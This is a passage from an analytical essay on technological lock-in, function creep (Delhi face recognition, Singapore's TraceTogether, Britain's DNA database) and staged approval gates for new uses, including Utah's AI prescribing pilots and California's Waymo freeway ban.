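| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
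| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |

Reactor costs nearly quadrupled in eight years, although costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. Manufacturers and utilities had expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt. An analysis by the US Energy Information Administration, which Gillespie and colleagues summarise, found that making a plant 25% larger would have cut the cost per kilowatt by 12% if it took no longer to build. But larger plants took about 18% longer, and the delay added more to the cost than the larger size saved. Other probable causes were tighter safety rules and the inexperience of the utilities, about half of which bought only one reactor. New orders almost stopped after 1975.

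These costs show how expensive it was to order dozens of plants before the first had produced any results. If utilities had ordered more slowly, later buyers could have seen how far the early plants exceeded their budgets. The costs do not show that light water was the wrong design, because utilities that rushed into gas-cooled reactors might have had the same overruns, or worse ones.

In one respect, the United States may have standardised its nuclear plants too little. Lester (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, compared American and French plants and found that the American ones had considerably worse operating performance. This was partly because American utilities used several variants of the light-water reactor, so experience with one was less useful for the others. Settling on a single design early risks choosing the wrong one, but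 it lets everyone learn from experience with the same design.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the danger of lock-in has been greatly exaggerated. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they use the competition between two types of video recorder, VHS and Betamax, to explain when lock-in would count as a market failure. If the two were equally good, it did no harm for one to win by chance. If Betamax later proved better in a way nobody could have foreseen, buyers might regret the outcome, but they had not made an avoidable mistake. The market failed only if people could have known that Betamax was better and had a practical way to choose it, but still ended up with VHS.

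They argue that such failures should be rare because someone could make money by preventing them. In the example where B starts at 4 and improves quickly, B's owner could pay the first 20 customers to choose it. The payments would start at 6 and shrink to almost nothing as B improved, totaling about 63. After that, customers would choose B without being paid, and 100 adopters would be better off by 390 in total. To recover the payments, the owner would need to capture only part of this gain through higher prices later. Waiting would cost the owner more, about 207 if 50 people had already adopted A.

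The true history of video recorders supports their scepticism, because a substantial head start did not save a product that lacked what customers wanted. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling it within months of arriving in 1977. The larger VHS cassette could record for longer at the same picture quality. When Betamax could record for two hours, VHS could record for four, which was long enough for a football game.

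Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because they had all trained on it. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims for its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, told Puffert that the advantage was about 10%, but even that is probably not enough to justify the cost of retraining.

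Puffert, an economic historian, replies that the critics have defined the problem too narrowly. People who adopt a new technology usually can't foresee how it will develop, so lock-in can be very costly without being anyone's mistake. His strongest example is Britain's small coal wagons, which suited the railways of the mid-19th century but remained in use until the mid-20th. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law required railways to compensate them, and replacing a few wagons saved little until most of the others had been replaced too. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. Another historian defended them as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers needed those. It is unclear whether Liebowitz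 and Margolis would count this as a failure, because nobody has estimated what it would have cost to change the law earlier.

The history of reactors complicates the argument about profit. As Liebowitz and Margolis predict, GE and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss to encourage early adoption, but they subsidised the design they already knew how to build. A subsidy can rescue a better design only if its owner has enough money and recognises the design's potential. In the early 1960s, the companies with the money had learned from the Navy how to build reactors.

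Harmful lock-in that people could have avoided at the time seems uncommon, or at least hard to prove. But those choosing a technology's first uses should also worry about lock-in that people could not have foreseen, because their choice affects how much they learn. The Commission could have built a second heavy-water plant, and the utilities could have waited for Oyster Creek. Either would have taken time and money but might have revealed problems while they were still inexpensive to fix.

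### Which early choices in AI could last?

A developer can rewrite software far more easily than a utility can replace a reactor, so AI lock-in is more likely to come from users, revenue and hardware than from the programs. The table lists conjectures, based on the mechanisms above, about how five early choices might persist.

| Early choice | What might make it persist | What might dislodge it |
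|---|---|---|
| Chat interfaces | People learn to work by typing requests, and other companies build products around them | Products that do a task without a conversation |
| Advertising | Free services attract users, and the company comes to depend on advertisers | Customers who will pay, or rules on what chatbots may promote |
| Companion products | Users become attached to a character that remembers them | Better products, or limits on design |
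| Chips | Programmers write software for existing chips, and chipmakers design for existing software | A new chip with a very large advantage |
| Data collection | Conversations help to improve the model, which attracts more users and more conversations | Better models that need less personal data |

Advertising and companion products are the closest parallels to the submarine, because their needs may differ from those of later uses. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to make its assistant pleasant and hard to stop using. If it then sold the same assistant to schools or clinics, where a good answer may be short or unwelcome, the design might suit them badly. That depends on how much of the design carries over, and the company may find it easy to train a separate version.

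The danger with chips is closer to Cowan's second route. Researchers may try a new kind of model on the chips they already have, see that it runs slowly and drop it, even though it might have done well on hardware made for it.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect, but it suggests that chat interfaces have not locked in the design of later products. Developers have built new kinds of product on general models without waiting for people to give up chatbots. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, produces a list of software flaws without any conversation.

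ChatGPT's rapid growth could give it a lasting lead, but user numbers don't show how many people would leave for a better product. Betamax also had a large lead before it lost to VHS. A better test would be to offer randomly chosen users a good alternative and see how many switch, then repeat the test a year later to see whether switching has become harder.

Some experiments directly support Cowan's idea that people stop exploring too soon, though only on a small scale. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, some people ended up giving the AI every problem, including the easy ones that humans did better. Biswas and colleagues found that people were slow to revise their opinion of an assistant. Neither experiment involved a market, where buyers can read reviews and sellers can offer free trials, so real customers may correct their mistakes faster.

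Buyers of AI may also be repeating the utilities' mistake of committing before they have the evidence. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and employers there who buy recruitment software before the rules take effect may build their procedures around products that were not designed to comply. The law may still force companies to change these products, and no one yet knows how expensive that will be.

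One possible precaution is to let people take their data with them when they leave a service. For a companion app, this could mean transferring the character's memories to a competitor, so that users do not have to start again. This would help a better company win customers. But if every company had copied the same attention-seeking design, being able to switch would not give users a real alternative.

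## How accepted uses widen into contested ones

People can put a technology to new uses without changing its design. Delhi's police acquired face recognition software in 2018 to find missing children, and by the end of 2019 they were using it to screen the crowd at a political rally. Such function creep complicates the plan to begin with uncontroversial uses, because a first use may be uncontroversial only while people don't know what will follow it.

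*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data, meaning what people understand the system to be for. The system becomes different in kind, but nobody notices the change in time to argue about it. If a hospital tests its breast scan reader on lung scans, publishes the results and asks a regulator for approval, it has expanded the use openly, which is not function creep. If it quietly passes the scans to an insurer, that is function creep. An open decision can still be a bad one, but opponents have a chance to stop it.

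An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research group, objects that this treats creep as an exception, when the ability to add functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That seems right for general-purpose AI models, which may need only new instructions to perform another task. Anyone choosing a first use for such a model should therefore expect proposals for other uses.

### Four routes from one use to the next

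In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) analyses how one decision can make another more likely, even if many supporters of the first oppose the second. He later stressed in *Slippery Slope June* that this can happen in many ways, several of which have little to do with what people usually mean by a slippery slope.

The simplest way an accepted use widens into a contested one is by lowering the cost of the contested one. Suppose a town of 100 voters considers street cameras to deter theft. The cameras cost 10, and adding face recognition to them later costs 2. The numbers are invented, but street cameras are one of Volokh's examples.

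| Voters | Cameras alone | Recognition, once the cameras exist | Cameras and recognition together, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 who want both at any price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 who want cameras but object to recognition | Yes | No | No |
| 20 who don't mind either but won't pay for cameras | No | Yes | No |
| 25 who object to both | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **55** | **55** | **35** |

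The town would have rejected the whole system at the start, but it adopts the system in two votes. The 20 people who wanted only cameras made this possible. If they dislike recognition more than they value cameras, they should have voted against the cameras too.

Accepting one use can also change people's attitudes toward others. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh suggests that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. What they infer depends on what they think those reasons were, so a government that explains a first use narrowly ("to find missing children") should set a weaker precedent than one that appeals to public safety in general. Attitude change may be a less powerful route than cost. Europeans, for example, accepted genetically engineered medicines for years without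 becoming much keener on genetically engineered food.

A third route is inattention. Voters and journalists have limited time, so a series of small changes may attract less opposition than one large change with the same result. Finally, Volokh explains in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that a decision can alter who has influence over the next one. His examples include changes to voting rules, but a new technology can have a similar effect. The company that sells the cameras and the officials who run them now have a reason to lobby for more.

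One objection to slippery slope arguments is that they defeat themselves. They assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions. But *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that people would then also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones, and so should avoid using them at all. The objection works best against vague warnings, and less well when someone can check the mechanism, for example by asking what it would cost to add face recognition to cameras that a town already owns.

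### Missing children in Delhi

In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the city's police to use face recognition specifically to find missing children, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). In August 2019 the software's accuracy was below 1%.

The police still went on to use the software at three national parades and then, in December 2019, at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Wire's *Delhi Police Is Now Using Facial Recognition Software to Screen Habitual Protestors* describes how everyone attending the rally walked through a metal detector, where a camera sent images of their faces to a control room. Within five seconds, the software compared each face with a set of images that included people the police had filmed at earlier protests. The aim was to keep out anyone who might shout slogans or raise a banner.

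The rally took place during nationwide protests against a new citizenship law (Chandran, 2019, *Privacy fears as Indian police use facial recognition at Modi rally*). The public learned of the screening, which the government had not previously acknowledged, from the newspaper The Indian Express, according to DW Akademie's *Indian protesters fear facial recognition*.

For several years, the law did very little to limit police use of face recognition. The News Minute's *Explained* reports that the system operates under an order that the Delhi police issued in June 2022, which allows them to look for suspects and known criminals. The police therefore authorized their own use of the system, more than two years after the rally. In July 2026, India still had no law dedicated to face recognition, and by then the police network included about 25,000 cameras. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital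 rights group, found through information requests that the police had introduced the technology without assessing its effect on privacy.

The courts took up the matter again after student protests in the summer of 2026. On 28 July the High Court suggested that a petitioner study the police's procedures and the data protection law and then file a new case (Prasad (2026), in *Jantar Mantar Protests*). Two weeks later the Supreme Court asked the government and the police to respond to a separate challenge (Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026)). The member of parliament who brought this challenge claims the police had earlier said the technology was only for tracing missing people and identifying the dead (The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026)).

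The police answered that they had looked only for people with criminal records and had not profiled the crowd. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that they identified 2,873 such people at the protest site in one week. This defence is weaker than it sounds because the police also told the court that the system holds details of people accused of serious offences, so a "record" need not mean a conviction. The software also has to check the other faces in a crowd to find a known one, even if it keeps none of them.

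### Contact tracing in Singapore

Singapore introduced the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to trace people exposed to COVID-19. The app, and later small tokens, recorded which other devices had been nearby. From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave blanket assurances that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to a speech in parliament published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021).

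The assurances were wrong. When a member of parliament asked on 4 January 2021 whether the police could use the data, a junior minister replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for an investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, the minister in charge of the programme admitted that he had not thought of the code when he spoke earlier (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). CSIS warned that this might damage public trust (*Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*).

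Nobody had widened the system on purpose. The police power was older than the app, but the law differed from what the public had heard. This is an unusually clear example of Koops's imperceptible change, since even the responsible minister had apparently missed it.

Parliament took up an urgent bill within a month. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, sets out the terms. The police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused it faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The limits overrode every other law, and the government had to delete the data after the pandemic. The law narrowed the old police power, though it still allowed more uses than the original promise had.

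In the month after the disclosure, only 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined (Mothership (2021)). By the end of April, 92% of the population over the age of six had the app or token, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan (2021)). Balakrishnan took the earlier figures as a sign that Singaporeans still trusted the system. They are poor evidence of that, because the government had already announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter many public places. Someone who had lost trust might still have kept the token to go shopping.

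The government handled the end of the system better than its beginning. It decided it no longer needed the system after 5 January 2024. By 1 February it had deleted the contact tracing data, except for the records in one murder case from May 2020, and it also dismantled the system's computers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

### From serious suspects to everyone arrested

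Britain's National DNA Database opened in 1995 and grew through a series of public laws. *The use of DNA in forensic policing* (Police Foundation, 2009) describes the main steps. A recordable offence is roughly any crime that can lead to prison, plus some lesser ones.

| Year of law | What changed in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Police may take samples from people they suspect of a serious offence, if a sample would help to prove or disprove it |
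| 1994 | The threshold drops to any recordable offence, and police may search for matches with other crimes |
| 2001 | Police no longer have to destroy samples after an acquittal or a dropped case |
| 2003 | Police may take a sample from anyone they arrest for a recordable offence, even if it has no bearing on the case |

The number of samples from individuals on the database rose from about 800,000 in 1999–2000 to nearly 4 million in 2005–06. The new laws and a government programme to add every known active offender both contributed to the growth.

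Parliament voted on each step, so this was more open than Delhi's rally. But police practice sometimes changed before the law did. Statewatch's *Police can keep DNA of innocent people indefinitely* traces the 2001 change to a history of police failing to comply with the old rules. Soon afterwards, a member of parliament asked how many innocent people were on the database and was told that 55,032 of 1,884,450 profiles, about 3%, carried a note that the person had been acquitted (Statewatch's *Over 50,000 "innocent" DNA profiles on database*).

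Widening the database does not seem to have helped police solve a larger share of crimes. Between 2002–03 and 2006–07 the number of people on it roughly doubled, but the share of recorded crimes that police solved with DNA stayed at about 0.37%. One probable reason is that police recover DNA from few crime scenes, and adding people to the database cannot help with the rest. Scotland deleted most people's records on acquittal, yet a sample from a Scottish crime scene was more likely to produce a match. Alec Jeffreys, who invented DNA fingerprinting, described the 2003 law as a bigger problem than searching the database for suspects' relatives (*The man behind the DNA fingerprints*).

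Two people who had not been convicted challenged the retention of their records. They lost in Britain's highest court but won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2008, in *S and Marper*. The court ruled that keeping unconvicted people's records indefinitely and indiscriminately was disproportionate. Parliament passed a new law in 2012, and the government deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles of innocent people, including 480,000 from children. It also destroyed 7,753,000 biological samples, according to Brokenshire (2013), in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*.

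This reversed much of the 2001 change twelve years later. It left most of the database in place, since police can still keep most convicted people's profiles indefinitely and some innocent people's for a limited time (*The UK National DNA Database*). *Was this an ending?* argues that the mass deletion even helped secure the database's future by putting it under stricter rules.

### Was the harmless use a cover?

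Critics sometimes go further and accuse sponsors of choosing a benign use to make a contested one acceptable. Project Plowshare, an American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, is the best test of this charge. The Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1957, hoping to blast out harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. Early in 1958 the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that demonstrating peaceful explosions would make world opinion more favourable to developing and testing weapons.

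During talks on a test ban, the Soviet Union objected that a country could use peaceful nuclear explosions to improve its weapons. A nuclear explosive for digging canals relies on the same physics as a bomb, and engineers learn about both from the same test.

Plowshare's supporters, led by the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the benefits were real. They expected nuclear explosives to dig a new canal across Central America far more cheaply than machines could. In 1961 American negotiators also offered to let the other side look inside the devices, which would have made it harder to hide a weapons test among the peaceful explosions.

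The record partly supports Teller's side. Only 27 of the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests belonged to Plowshare. The first Plowshare test came in December 1961, after both superpowers had openly resumed weapons testing, so the weapons laboratories had little need to disguise their tests as civilian ones. Gas companies also helped fund some of the blasts. Strauss's remark shows that improving the image of weapons was one motive, but others in the programme evidently wanted the canals and the gas.

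Plowshare failed as public relations. Calling the explosions peaceful did not remove the main objection to them, which was radiation. The Iñupiat village of Point Hope in Alaska opposed a plan to blast a harbour nearby, and the Commission shelved it in 1962. A test excavation in Nevada that year made a crater about 390 metres wide and spread fallout over several states. The gas blasts released gas, but it was radioactive and nobody sold it to households.

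India's 1974 nuclear test is stronger evidence for the charge. India called the device a peaceful nuclear explosive, and made it with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

One way to test whether a benign use is a cover for a contested one is to ask whether its sponsors would still want it if the contested use were impossible. Singapore's government probably would have, since it needed contact tracing and later dismantled the system. In Delhi, a court ordered the search for missing children, so the police can't have invented it as an excuse. Function creep did not require deception in either city. That makes it harder to prevent, because checking the sponsors' motives at the start would not have revealed the risk.

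### From blood to groceries

Widening can also be good. In October 2016, the California company Zipline began flying blood by drone to hospitals in Rwanda, where mountain roads make deliveries slow. It later expanded to Ghana, and in 2021 it began delivering for Walmart in Arkansas.

The medical use worked well. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 orders of blood products placed between 2017 and 2019. Drone deliveries took 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the researchers' estimates for travel by road. Hospitals could keep less blood in stock because they could get more at short notice, and after a year they were throwing away 67% less expired blood. The study did not measure whether more patients survived, but about 43% of the orders were emergencies, and an hour can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding.

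Scholars such as Kristin Bergtora Sandvik have criticised the drone industry for treating Africa as a testing ground and for using humanitarian work to improve the image of drones. Zipline did gain flying experience in Rwanda before American regulators would have allowed the same service at home, and that experience helped its business in richer countries. Rwandan families bore the risk of a drone crashing into their homes while Zipline learned lessons that later benefited shoppers in Arkansas.

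But Rwandans also got the main benefit, and got it first, which is the reverse of what some people with sickle cell disease feared from gene editing. The Rwandan government chose the service and paid for it, and Zipline stayed after its retail business began. The criticism would be much stronger if the company had tested grocery deliveries over Rwandan villages, or left once it had enough data. It is harder to judge whether Rwanda was fairly compensated for its role.

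The move into retail was not function creep in Koops's sense either. Everyone could see that delivering shopping was a new use for the drones, and the company needed permission from another country's aviation regulator before starting. A police force, by contrast, can give an existing database a new purpose without anyone outside the force noticing.

### Which limits have held?

Promises were the weakest safeguard. Singapore's ministers gave assurances that were false at the time. In Delhi, the High Court named a purpose, but the police added others within two years.

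Legal limits have a mixed record. Singapore's 2021 law apparently held until the government shut TraceTogether down, although most of the evidence comes from the government itself. Britain's Parliament changed its limits three times between 1994 and 2003. Other countries have been stricter. *Forensic DNA databases in European countries* compared the rules for adding and removing profiles in 22 European jurisdictions and classed 13 as restrictive and nine as expansive. The comparison covers the written rules, not how often police obeyed them or whether legislators later loosened them.

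Keeping data separate helps if it stops anyone from combining it. TraceTogether stored most records on people's own devices and erased them after 25 days, so the police had to obtain a particular person's phone or token and could not search the whole population. Delhi's separate lists gave much less protection because the police could run the same software on all of them. A 2019 investigation found three lists, covering people with police records, terrorism suspects and supposed troublemakers at protests.

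An expiry date is most useful when it requires deletion. A later parliament can repeal a limit on how officials use data, but it can't recover samples that a laboratory has destroyed. Singapore's law contained no fixed date and left a minister to decide when the system was no longer needed for the pandemic. The minister eventually did, but a less scrupulous one could have found reasons to wait. An AI developer would have a further problem, because deleting a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

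How well fresh authorisation works as a check depends on who gives it. Zipline had to satisfy independent regulators, whereas Delhi's police authorised themselves. The strongest check on Britain's database came from a court that Parliament did not control, but the court's judgment came seven years after the 2001 law, and the government took almost five more years to finish deleting the records.

No one seems to have counted how often such safeguards succeed. The original limits failed in all three of these data systems, but those cases are famous because they failed. A system that keeps to its purpose for 20 years rarely makes the news, so the true failure rate is probably lower than they suggest. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) examines why creep happens in DNA databases and how to control it. A useful next step would be to take every database that a country created in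 one year and check after a decade whether the original limits had held.

Strong limits can also make good first uses easier to start. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh discusses constitutional rules as a remedy for cases where people reject a useful measure only because they fear what it will lead to. In the invented town, the 20 voters who like cameras but object to face recognition ought to vote against the cameras if they expect recognition to follow. They could safely vote for the cameras if face recognition were banned by a rule that the council could not easily repeal.

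## Deciding when to move from one use to the next

A town may accept street cameras because face recognition is banned, but it might later have good reasons to lift the ban. Other expansions are less alarming, such as letting a proven system read medical scans without a second opinion. In either case, someone has to decide whether the first use has gone well enough to allow the next. A gate sets the terms of that decision early, before the people running the first use have jobs and customers that depend on the answer.

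A gate should specify the evidence required, who judges it, what happens if it falls short, and how to reverse the expansion if it goes badly. For example, a hospital might let software clear healthy breast scans on its own once it has read 50,000 scans alongside two radiologists and missed no more cancers than they did. The screening programme would count the misses, because the supplier has an interest in the result. If the software fell short, it would remain a second reader for another year. After an expansion, the hospital would keep enough radiologists to take the work back within a week.

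Keeping the ability to return to the old method is the easiest part to neglect, because it costs money even while everything is going well. A hospital that lets its spare radiologists go can still switch the software off, but it will have too few radiologists to read the scans.

### Medicines and gene drives

Drug regulators have the most experience with requiring evidence before a product's use expands. A company usually tests a new medicine on a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on as many as several thousand. Any approval covers a stated use, and the company needs more evidence to add another.

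The first use is often narrow. In September 2014 the FDA approved the cancer drug Keytruda for people with advanced melanoma whose disease had worsened despite other treatment. These patients had few alternatives, so the FDA could accept more uncertainty than it would for healthier patients. It extended the approval to some lung cancers a year later, and then to many other cancers. In 2021 the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the approval for one type of lung cancer because a further trial had not shown that patients lived longer, while the other approvals stayed in place.

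However, a technology can spread to new uses without passing these gates. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, most with little or no scientific support. Withdrawing approval can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until 2023.

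Gene drives are a harder case because they can spread through a wild population even if they harm the animals that carry them. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to nearly all of them. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends four phases: laboratory studies, confined trials, open releases of increasing size, and monitoring after deployment.

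This looks like drug testing, but the phases do different work.

| | New medicine | Gene-drive mosquito |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk of the first trial | Volunteers who have consented | Everyone living nearby, including those who object |
| Whether the trial can stay small | Yes | Only if geography or the drive's design confines it |
| How to step back | Stop giving the drug | Perhaps release a second drive to counteract the first, which nobody has tried in the wild |

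Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used mathematical models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* to show that even a small release could spread widely. The smallest open trial of such a drive might therefore become a full deployment. A drug company can change its plans between a trial of 50 people and one of 500, but with an invasive drive the outcome depends almost entirely on the decision to make the first release.

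Scientists have tried to restore the missing steps. Some are designing gene drives that die out after a number of generations. Target Malaria, a research group, planned to begin in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that had no drive, and released sterile males there in 2019. The team learned from the release how to rear and track the insects and how to consult villagers. The release could not show how a drive would spread, because the team had chosen sterile mosquitoes without one. The government ended the project in August 2025, before any gene-drive mosquito had been released there.

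### How much a clean record proves

Most gates depend on a record of few or no failures. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true error rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. An international guideline that drug regulators adopted in 1994 uses the same arithmetic. Under it, if none of 100 patients has a serious side effect in a year, that is reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%.

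| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors that this rate would cause among 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

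If the first 100 cases are clean, the upper limit is about 3%, and if all 500 are clean, it is about 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower. A limit of 0.6% may well be low enough to let an AI prescribe acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but it would be too high for blood thinners.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A physician can see that a cream is wrong for the patient's stated symptoms, but not that the patient forgot to mention a pregnancy or will develop a severe rash in three weeks. Reviewers also get tired. An AI that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making none in 100 cases. If the physician catches only half of the errors, the chance that the physician sees none in those 100 cases rises to 61%.

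A company may also try more than once. Suppose it restarts the count after fixing each fault, but the fixes don't help. An AI with a 1% error rate then has about a 75% chance of producing a clean run of 100 within three attempts. A judge who sees only the successful run will think the evidence is much stronger than it is, so the gate should require the company to report failed attempts too.

The cases are not always independent. If the first 500 patients are mostly young adults with similar skin, they amount to far fewer than 500 separate tests of how well the AI works for everyone else. An update to the model may also make the old record irrelevant.

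The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect deterioration. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 1%. Each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of including an error. On average, the physician would need five or six weeks to find the first one, and by then the AI would have made about 55 errors. These volumes are invented, but they show why a gate should specify the sample's size as well as its frequency.

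### Utah's other pilots

Another of Utah's agreements, with the company Legion, allows some disagreement between the AI and physicians. Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. The next 1,000 are reviewed after they go to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must be above 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

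The first threshold, agreement in more than 98% of 250 cases, allows at most four disagreements. An AI that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing. It would then almost certainly fail the second threshold, but only after about 30 patients had received a decision that a physician thought wrong. Using two thresholds is a sensible way to limit the harm when an AI passes the first by luck.

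Agreement is an imperfect measure, though, because it gives an unnecessary referral the same weight as a dangerous renewal, and because a physician who sees the AI's answer first may be inclined to accept it. A better gate would require physicians to record their decisions before seeing the AI's, and would stop the pilot after a single error of the most dangerous kinds.

Utah's first prescription pilot, run by the company Doctronic, led to a dispute over who should judge its refills. The pilot began in January 2026 and lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes early stages covering 250 patients and then 1,000. The state's medical licensing board urged the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend the pilot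 immediately. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board believed it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care. The office refused, pointing out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

The reply convincingly answers the charge that patients were in immediate danger. It is less convincing about the next stage, when that physician would no longer check refills in advance. The office's official goals include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and a body that recruits companies to a programme may be reluctant to find that the programme has failed. The office does need the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the medical board, which had the relevant expertise, could only advise.

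The acne pilot has stricter limits on scope. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months. The company may not use its exemption to offer anything outside its written proposal, and any change to the proposal needs the signatures of all parties. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The exemption lapses unless the state extends it, so the company has to justify continuing the pilot, rather than critics having to justify ending it.

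Utah added more pilots before the 12-month Doctronic pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions, had finished. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots in October, for acne, refills and pelvic floor therapy. Not waiting may be reasonable, because the Doctronic results would provide little evidence about treating acne. Before an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already made a diagnosis and the patient has already tried the drug, but neither safeguard is in place when an AI starts a treatment.

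### Waymo and the construction closure

Waymo has one of the best safety records of any AI system that works without human supervision. According to the company's own analyses, its cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get around police holding back traffic. The motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit at the closure (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

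The record can be accurate and the ban justified, because a good average can include poor performance in one kind of driving. Suppose 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, human drivers crashed equally often per mile on every kind of road, and Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers on freeways. If Waymo's cars had 84% fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere else, they would still have about 80% fewer overall. Construction closures are a tiny part of freeway driving, so a serious fault there could have no noticeable effect on the total. A car that enters a closure at speed is also unusually dangerous to workers on foot.

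Waymo had taken the earlier steps. It expands through trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that it had opened freeways in only five of its areas. Repetition was probably the decisive factor. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the November incidents happened even after restrictions and corrections. A failure that recurs after a repair is more serious than a first failure because it shows that the company did not understand the fault or could not fix it.

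The ban could itself lead to more crashes, since some passengers will travel instead with human drivers, who may crash more often. California limited this risk by removing only freeways from Waymo's permit. The company still carries passengers on city streets, where most of its evidence comes from. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The regulator has not set a numerical threshold for this, which leaves it room for judgement but gives Waymo little idea of how much evidence would be enough.

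### Srivastava's scheme

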